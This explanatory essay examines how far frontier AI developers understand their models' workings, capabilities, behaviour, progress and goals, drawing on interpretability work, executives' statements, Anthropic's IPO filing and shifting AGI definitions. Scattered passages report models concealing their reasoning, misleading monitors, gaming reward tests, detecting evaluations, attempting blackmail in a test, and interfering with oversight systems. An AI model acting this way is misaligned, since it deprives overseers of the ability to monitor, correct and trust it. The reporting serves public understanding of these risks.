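# Do AI companies understand what they are building and why? The evidence on developers' self-knowledge

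## What it means for a developer to understand its own system

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their best-known products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are built on large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text and can also write software or operate a computer. The developers publish assessments of what their models can do, forecasts of what later models will do, and reasons for building them. Some of their leaders say publicly that they do not fully understand how the models work. Developer self-knowledge is how accurately such a company knows how its systems work, what they can do, how they will behave, how fast they are improving and what they are for. A company can know a great deal about one of these and very little about another,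 largely because of how it makes its models.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The operations multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights. A leading model has billions or trillions of them. Before training, the network's output is gibberish. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the output.

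Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, describe the work in stages. Developers first collect and filter text from across the internet. Pre-training follows, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training program feeds the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then looks up the token that really came next and computes an error, the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. For each weight, the program works out how a slight change would affect the loss, and takes a small step downhill:

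new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

Once the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the loss on that passage has fallen to 0.51. Training on billions or trillions of examples produces a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the model into a product. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning. A scoring procedure gives each output a reward, and the program adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check that code runs or a sum is correct. Finally, developers add filters, web access and other tools around the model.

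A developer chooses much about its system. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the choices for the simpler case of a network that learns from examples: the architecture (how many artificial neurons there are and how they connect), the training data, the learning algorithm, and settings such as the learning rate. For a language model, the developer also chooses the rewards. Nobody chooses the individual weights or the computation they carry out together.

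Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that any student can follow them. After training, researchers can read every weight and repeat every calculation, so they have a complete description of the network, but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the difficulty of compressing what the network has learned into a short description. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a similarly short list for Go. A network that plays Go well therefore has to contain much of the game's complexity, and one with broad abilities has to contain much of the world's.

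People often say that developers grow AI systems rather than write them. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), credits the idea to Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, who likes to say that the systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but these choices don't determine the plant's exact shape. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the same comparison in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), saying that developers have much less power to design particular behaviours than they do with ordinary software. But developers can read every parameter of a system and rerun its training with one condition changed, and a gardener can do nothing equivalent with a plant. Lillicrap and Kording also count knowledge of the training recipe as real understanding, because it lets engineers build useful variants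 and make some predictions about them.

Even what developers do specify only approximates what they want. Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting the next word only partly overlaps with giving helpful, accurate answers. The safety training that developers add later may not carry over to every input. Users have sometimes got past it by writing a request in a language that is rare in the training data, or simply by putting the request in the past tense.

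### Five separate questions

"Does the company understand its model?" therefore breaks up into at least five questions:

1. How does it work? Which internal computation turns this input into that output?
2. What can it do, if someone skilled tries to get the most out of it?
3. What will it do in situations that nobody tested?
4. How fast will its successors improve?
5. What is it for? What is the company trying to build, and to what end?

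The last question is about the company, and no measurement of the model will answer it. The other four are about the technology. A November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows that a developer can make much more progress on one of these than on the others.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's main internal measure of pre-training, log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token on text kept out of training (here, OpenAI's own code). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens on average. A later model, at about 0.76 (2.1 tokens), began to solve open problems in mathematics, which nobody had predicted from the log-perplexity curve. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70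 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and adds that OpenAI "may not be testing for them today".

OpenAI can thus answer the question of speed fairly well but, for its next models, can answer the question of ability only poorly. Even its answer on speed is partial. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, observes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while post-training made the models far more capable. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning before an answer greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity.

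### Not knowing, being wrong, and not telling

A company can fail on any of the five questions by not knowing the answer, by being confident in a wrong answer, or by knowing the answer and not disclosing it. These failures can look alike from outside, but they call for different remedies, since more research helps with ignorance but not with secrecy.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish "gaps in scientific understanding" from "information asymmetries". One gap is that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Another is that they cannot give a numerical assurance that a given harmful behaviour will not occur. The asymmetries concern things that developers do know, such as what data they used, what safety problems arose during development, and how a model did on internal tests. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this, such as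 trade secrets and security, but withholding it can also hide the use of unlicensed data. A clear example of such an asymmetry came in November 2026, when the independent evaluator METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR as saying that the published version lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, because Anthropic had redacted them.

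Confident error is harder to assess. One useful measure is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often statements prove true. Suppose a developer makes 20 statements of the form "we are 90% confident that this model cannot do X". If the developer is well calibrated, about 18 will hold up. If only 12 do, it was right 60% of the time and overconfident by 30 percentage points. Suppose a second developer makes the same 20 statements with 60% confidence, and 12 hold up. It knows no more about its models than the first developer does, but people relying on its statements know how reliable they are and can add safeguards accordingly.

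Calibration can be judged only over many statements. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That estimate counts against his forecast but is weak evidence about his calibration, since even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 80% ranges should miss one time in five.

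### When results are enough without a mechanism

The best argument that developers may already know enough about their systems is that engineers and doctors often rely on things they cannot explain. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argued that careful testing is often a better guide than theory, and that medicine should prefer an accurate system to an explainable one. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which takes the other side, recounts his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and still cannot say why lithium steadies mood. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus in this dispute and no movement towards one.

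Metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, is a good test of the argument. More than 150 million people take it each year, according to *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology*. Researchers know it makes the liver produce less sugar, but *From Current Therapeutics to Multitarget Ligands* reports that they still do not fully understand how.

A long record made metformin safe to use. The review *Metformin* dates its approval in Europe and Canada to 1957, and it did not reach American patients until 1995. The main fear was lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which occurs in roughly 3 to 9 patients per 100,000 treated for a year. A trial that followed 1,000 people for a year would most likely have no cases, so doctors needed data from many more patients over many years to be reassured. *Navigating Metabolic Challenges in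 Ovarian Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of 347 trials and cohort studies that found no more lactic acidosis with metformin than with other diabetes drugs. The molecule stayed the same throughout those decades. Its close chemical relatives phenformin and buformin, popular in the 1960s, left the market in the late 1970s because they caused lactic acidosis more often, so doctors could not rely on metformin's good record to judge similar drugs.

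This worked because the trials looked for a known harm, the effects stayed stable across patients and years, and the product changed slowly. AI models meet some of these conditions better than others.

Developers can easily run trials on a model, and they run a great many, but nobody can list the possible harms in advance as doctors could with metformin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do, and says that established methods cannot provide high confidence about worst cases. It cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Testing can also miss rare faults that affect many users. A fault that appears once in a million conversations would almost certainly escape a test of 10,000, but if each of the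 700 million or more people whom Bengio and colleagues count as weekly users held one conversation in a week, it would appear about 700 times that week. Unlike a tablet, a model may also detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can change the behaviour under test.

A released model's weights stay the same until the developer updates them, so in that sense the product is as stable as a pill, but the conditions in which people use it vary. One of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a complaint about training data, that users can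 check whether their own case resembles that data, and that a wrong answer can still come with a plausible explanation. Their reply is fair for an eye scanner but weaker for a general-purpose model, because people use such a model for almost anything and the developer usually keeps its training data private.

Slow change is the condition AI most clearly fails to meet. The best systems improve substantially from month to month, and each new version is closer to a related drug, such as phenformin, than to another batch of metformin. Even small changes can matter without showing up in tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

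The medical argument therefore applies to a fair amount of ordinary use. A company that wants a fixed model to sort invoices can test it on a few thousand real ones and learn most of what it needs to know without understanding the weights. The argument gives much less support to claims that a model will never help someone build a weapon, or that next year's model will behave like this year's. In such cases, people have practical reasons to want to know the mechanism. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, warns that opaque systems fail silently when the population changes and that their users have no means of repairing them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) also argues that understanding is valuable because it helps people anticipate, diagnose and correct failures.

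### Which evidence bears on which question

Statements by leaders and employees address all five questions, but they are evidence of what people in the company believe and need to be checked against stronger evidence. Checks by outsiders can help with any of the first four questions. They are also the main way to find out whether a company doesn't know something or knows it and hasn't said so.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it most | Main limit of that evidence |
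|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Interpretability: research that explains behaviour from the computations inside a model | The methods rely on large simplifying assumptions |
| What can it do? | Capability evaluations, usually run by the developer before release | A model's failure at a task does not prove that it lacks the ability |
| What will it do in new situations? | Incidents, and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour | Incidents come too late to prevent the first harm, and tests cover few situations |
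| How fast will successors improve? | Earlier estimates set against later measurements | A rate of progress does not reveal which abilities come next |
| What is it for? | Declared goals, set beside what the company does | Goals can be vague, and companies can change them |

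## What company leaders and employees say they understand

### Leaders' statements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known admission in an April 2025 essay. He wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. People usually quote that sentence alone, but the full essay makes a narrower claim. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain "at a specific or precise level" why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake on a task it usually gets right. In a footnote, Amodei compares AI models with economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail.

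Amodei was mainly addressing how a model works, but he also drew a conclusion about how models will behave in new situations. He argued that because developers can't see the mechanism, they can't "meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour and struggle to rule it out. He did not think this ignorance was permanent. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and Amodei said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

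Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the same admission more briefly. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," he told a summit in Geneva in 2024, and Axios quoted the remark again in a 2025 column. In a better-known statement, posted on X on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Those consequences depend on employers, hackers and governments as well as on the model, so a company could trace every computation inside Astra and still not know them. The post is therefore poor evidence of how well OpenAI understands Astra, although TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* treats it as a sign that people may never fully understand the model itself.

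Five days later, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown, more than designed", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026), he added that even the researchers who train these systems can't yet fully describe or understand how they work overall. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend.) He was more confident about how fast AI will advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, reads him as expecting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve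 their own successors, within a few years.

The most useful part of Pachocki's essay is about reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI relies heavily on this method, and he reported that it is becoming less reliable. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* gives his reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, they are getting better at manipulating it, and some of their abilities no longer depend on writing anything down. Other researchers can test each of these claims, unlike the general statement that nobody understands AI.

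Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, spoke at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI in May 2026. NDTV quotes him as saying his team keeps finding things inside models that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. "I don't know what that means," he said. This too is about how models work, and it describes partial knowledge, since the team can find such a state and observe what it does but can't say what it means.

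The other frontier developers have said less. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released what Axios described as the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. The company called them "a microscope" and said that researchers could use them to look for mismatches between the reasoning a model gives and its internal state. This suggests that the company can't already read its models' internal states. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argues that people will come to understand the machines better, which implies that they don't yet. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has mostly talked about danger. In Riyadh in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. Comparable remarks from Meta's leaders are hard to find. According to the 2025 Axios column, none of the companies disputes the basic point. Their silence is weak evidence that they agree, although a company that could explain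 its models would have a commercial reason to say so.

Few of these statements are about what models can do. Anthropic made one in its August 2026 risk report, writing that it was "less confident" than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has also written about the limits of its knowledge in its prospectus, a legal document that describes the company to people who may buy its shares. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent a confidential draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Reuters reporters saw a draft of the prospectus in September, and the company filed the public version on 26 October. American law lets investors sue if a prospectus misstates or omits a material fact, so lawyers check its wording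 far more carefully than they would an essay or a post on X.

The "risk factors" section, which covers what could go wrong, is unusually long in both the draft and public versions of Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) compares the draft with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives the page count for the public version.

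| Prospectus | Pages on risk | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, draft seen in September 2026 | about 80 | 261 (main body) | 31% |
| Anthropic, public filing of October 2026 | 93 | 335 (whole filing) | 28% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | about 38 | 277 (main body) | 14% |

The apparent drop from 31% to 28% probably means nothing, because one total leaves out part of the document and the other doesn't. Length is also a crude measure of how serious the risks are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600. But the same chart gives 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that is not widely seen as a threat to civilisation.

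In its draft filing, Anthropic told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training, and that the company may not discover them until after release, when they have already caused a serious incident. It also wrote that models may notice when the company is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Wang and Soni quote both passages. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public filing that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include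 blowback from runaway AI*.

These passages touch on four of the five questions: how models work, what they can do, how they will behave and how fast they will improve. They are also admissions that a company selling reliability to businesses would rather not make. But a company doesn't necessarily expect every risk it lists. Leaving out a risk that comes true can lead to a lawsuit, and listing one that never does has almost no downside, so lawyers include nearly everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic's listed commercial risks include governments coming to see Claude as sentient and people raising questions of "digital slavery". A sceptical Los Angeles Times column,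 *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), concludes that the filing goes a bit further than most but is otherwise typical.

Verb tense is a rough guide to how much weight a company's statement deserves, because investors can check claims about the past and present against events, whereas "could" and "may" commit the company to very little. Anthropic wrote that people "have been" able to circumvent its safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company also acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external use of its models, and that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them. Retellings can easily lose the distinction between what has happened and what might. One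 press account presents behaviour resembling blackmail as a worry about future systems only, whereas Mills reports Anthropic as disclosing that AI models, including its own, have already shown it. Mills's version fits Anthropic's 2025 statement that Claude had threatened to expose an engineer's affair in a test with fictional emails, behaviour the company could not fully explain.

A risk section can list too many dangers and still play down the worst one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the whole document, argues that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice ("concerns have been raised"), and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. According to The State of AI, a small news site, using the language of Anthropic's own safety staff would have given hostile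 lawyers a signed concession, but with milder language, one of its team leaders would be on record contradicting the company. The filing gives no probability of catastrophe, although the chief executive has given one in public, so an investor can't tell from it whether Anthropic thinks the chance is one in a million or one in five.

### What employees say

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. He said so under his own name while still working there. In September 2026, he wrote in a post quoted by Axios that alignment auditing, which means checking a model for hidden bad tendencies, "is starting to get really hard" and that his field will need new techniques to keep up. Hubinger is well placed to know how hard his job has become, but his extinction estimate depends on much that he can't observe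 at work, including what governments and rival companies will do.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and explained why on X. On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* reports that he said of AI models, "We don't know how to prevent them from developing goals of their own," and added that developers lack the safeguards to stop models from acting on such goals. He also said that, on the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a more urgent forecast he gave to the Wall Street Journal, that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Having worked at two of the leading companies, Coxon can speak to what methods they had, but that experience gives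 less support to his forecasts.

The third account is an Axios report, published on 24 November 2026 and based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, about models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had found it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to keep the systems under control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says one reason is that advanced models can learn, during reinforcement learning, to game the tests that earn them rewards and to get past their guardrails.

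Two dozen sources are a lot for a story about two secretive companies, and they gave details that outsiders could not have known. But readers can't tell how many of them saw the behaviour themselves and how many heard about it from colleagues. Alarmed people are also more likely to call a reporter. Even so, some sources thought the companies could fix the problems while others wanted training to stop, and this disagreement makes a coordinated message less likely. The companies' spokespeople replied mildly and did not deny what the sources described. OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

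### Is "we do not understand it" marketing?

Many people suspect that this talk helps sell the product. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, suggests that the more mysterious and powerful AI seems, the more valuable a company that claims to be controlling it becomes. Anthropic has built much of its brand on safety, so an alarming essay by its chief executive fits that brand. Tom's Hardware finds the timing of Pachocki's essay "a little suspect" because it came out when cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. In its view, AI developers have always marketed their products by asking customers to imagine how capable the next ones will be.

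Others think the companies are seeking influence. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* that the calls for caution seem meant to win over investors before the companies list their shares. He also said the largest developers could shut out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice: "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector." Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, complained in the same article that the companies are writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from that agency.

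The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026; roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI must not scare us") argues that "grown, not designed" is a way of shifting responsibility, because people choose the loss function, the data and the optimiser, and can switch the training off. It distinguishes being unable to interpret a system from being unable to control it, and argues that Pachocki has turned a gap in current science into a claim that AI is unknowable in principle. It also sees a contradiction in his plan to build an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, because OpenAI would be using one thing it doesn't understand to help it understand another. In Italy, Key4biz similarly complains that Pachocki describes an industrial strategy as if it were a law of nature, which draws attention away from who decided to accelerate and who is paying for it.

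Others think the fears are exaggerated. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, calls them a "distraction" and says that if the developers can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". President Trump has called the concerns "a hoax", and Chinese state media described Anthropic's warnings as a response to Chinese competition, while conceding that AI needs monitoring. Tom's Hardware collects these reactions in *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips on which the developers train their models. He objects to the alarm, but he doesn't claim that anyone can explain how the models work.

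One reply to the marketing charge is that people with nothing to sell agree with the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Xataka notes that he takes no money from companies that make generative AI and is gloomier than most of their executives. He says that he contributed a learning algorithm, and that nobody understands what then happens inside the machine. Hinton has not worked at a frontier developer for three years, so he is a better source on the general problem than on any current model.

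Lillicrap and Kording made the same point about neural networks in 2019, three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Olah has also published years of technical papers on the structures his team finds inside models, which other researchers can check and build on. It would be strange to publish these papers if the difficulty were invented.

Admitting ignorance also costs the companies money. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that customers keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because developers can't set firm limits on its mistakes, and that some uses are legally impossible, such as mortgage decisions, which lenders must be able to explain. On 14 and 15 September 2026, after he called for slower development, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion. But shares recovered once Amodei and Altman had stressed that their companies would not invest less. The 2025 essay's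 admission of ignorance also resembles a sales pitch, since Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" over competitors.

The suspicion about motives therefore seems reasonable for some statements but not others. Companies gain from warning about how powerful their next model will be, and from proposing safety rules that they would write themselves, so readers should discount both. They gain much less from saying that nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, and people outside the companies say this too. Huxiu's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on motive, and part of it is right. A developer that chose the data and the rewards and released the model is responsible for those decisions, however little it understands the weights. But a developer can control training without controlling what the trained model does, and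 Pachocki said that the methods fall short on the latter. The charge of mysticism doesn't fit Amodei, who expects researchers to solve the problem within ten years.

### What testimony can settle

Researchers are reliable sources on what they can't do. When Olah says he doesn't know what a structure means, or Hubinger says auditing is getting harder, there is little reason to doubt that they mean it, and their jobs put them among the people most likely to know if a solution existed. But they speak for their own teams, and a colleague on another team may know more. Saying "we do not understand it" also leaves unclear how much they don't understand.

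Testimony is much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. That range overlaps with Musk's 10% to 20%, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" is compatible with both, but Coxon's "more likely than not" is far higher. The four men were not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years, and Coxon's was for losing control of AI, which could happen without causing extinction. Each estimate concerns a single event that has not happened, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters are. Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon also had access to many of the same models, yet Coxon's estimate is still far from Amodei's.

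Signed and dated statements also establish when a company knew something. After 26 October 2026, Anthropic can't claim that it was unaware of gaps in its monitoring. If a failure later occurs in one of those gaps, the company will have to explain why it left the gap open.

Companies' statements about causes need more checking than their admissions do, even when the statements are formal. In 2026 Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's account of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position. In the prospectus it still blamed a configuration error for connecting the models to the internet, but about their goals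 it said only that its investigation had found no evidence that the models pursued aims beyond their assigned tasks.

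## What companies say they are building, and why

Frontier developers usually say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, or superintelligence, meaning AI that goes well beyond it. Neither term has a settled meaning. An early definition of AGI, which METR dates to 1997, comes from writing on international security. It covers systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. Companies have since written their own definitions, which differ so much that the same model can meet one but not another.

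### The stated targets

OpenAI's April 2018 Charter gives the most quoted definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI and its main corporate backer, Microsoft, agreed on similar wording but added that the systems must also generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion.

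Dario Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise and prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote worker would, and works alone on tasks that last days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, at ten or more times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his essay on interpretability, he wrote that it could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

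*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines five levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. The levels compare a system with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The next two levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest requires outperforming every human. The researchers put the ChatGPT of 2023 at Emerging and thought Competent was closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Co-author Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also uses "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the mental tasks that people can typically do.

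Meta and Microsoft prefer the term "superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence" that November. He meant very advanced AI, often specialised in a field such as medicine, that stays within limits and always serves people.

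| Target | What would show that a company had reached it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | A model beats people at more than half of paid work, weighted by value | Whether physical work counts, and which people the model has to beat |
| The profit condition | About $100 billion in profits, or a convincing forecast of them | Who judges the forecast |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Many fast copies, working alone for weeks, produce prize-worthy results in most fields | Who decides what is prize-worthy |
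| "Competent" AGI | A score at or above the median skilled adult on a broad set of mental tasks | Which tasks belong in the set |
| Legg's "Minimal AGI" | Determined testers cannot find an ordinary mental task that the agent fails | How long they have to search |
| Meta's "personal superintelligence" | Zuckerberg named no measurement | How capable it has to be |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | Trials in each field against the best human experts | Whether it "always" serves people, which no finite set of tests can show |

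Meta's target is the hardest to check because Zuckerberg mostly described who would have the technology and what they would use it for. Legg's is among the easiest, at least when an agent falls short, because a single ordinary task it can't do is enough to show that.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI has worded its definition of AGI in at least half a dozen ways. *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, refers to "automated systems" instead of the Charter's "highly autonomous" ones. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, which became public at a trial in 2026, used almost exactly the Charter's words, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

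The changes since 2023 have been larger. In a February 2023 post, OpenAI described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which defines it by intelligence rather than work. The profit condition dates from an agreement made that year. In July 2024 OpenAI introduced a five-level scale for its progress, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on it. By January 2025 Altman was writing about moving on to superintelligence, and Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI is turning its attention to 'superintelligence'*, noted that he hadn't specified which definition of AGI he meant. Three months later OpenAI (2025) told a court that AGI was artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", leaving out both autonomy and economic value. That September, Altman suggested a quite different test when he asked the physicist David Deutsch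 whether a future model would count as AGI if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how. Deutsch agreed that it would, as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports.

These versions are tests of different abilities, so passing one doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, a model could solve quantum gravity and still be useless to a plumber or a nursing home.

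For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that from 2019 Microsoft had commercial rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. On 27 April 2026 they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

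Brockman made his remarks about GPT-6 Astra four months later, when a declaration no longer had consequences under that contract and no panel had to confirm it. He told reporters that people might look back on this period as the arrival of AGI, and that "it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted by Siegler). Fortune (2026) adds that he linked the start of the "AGI era" to models that can operate a computer, a much less demanding standard than the Charter's. Some retellings made his remarks more definite, such as The Next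 Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which has him saying outright that Astra qualifies. Information Age found AI experts who questioned whether the AGI era had begun at all.

### One model, three verdicts

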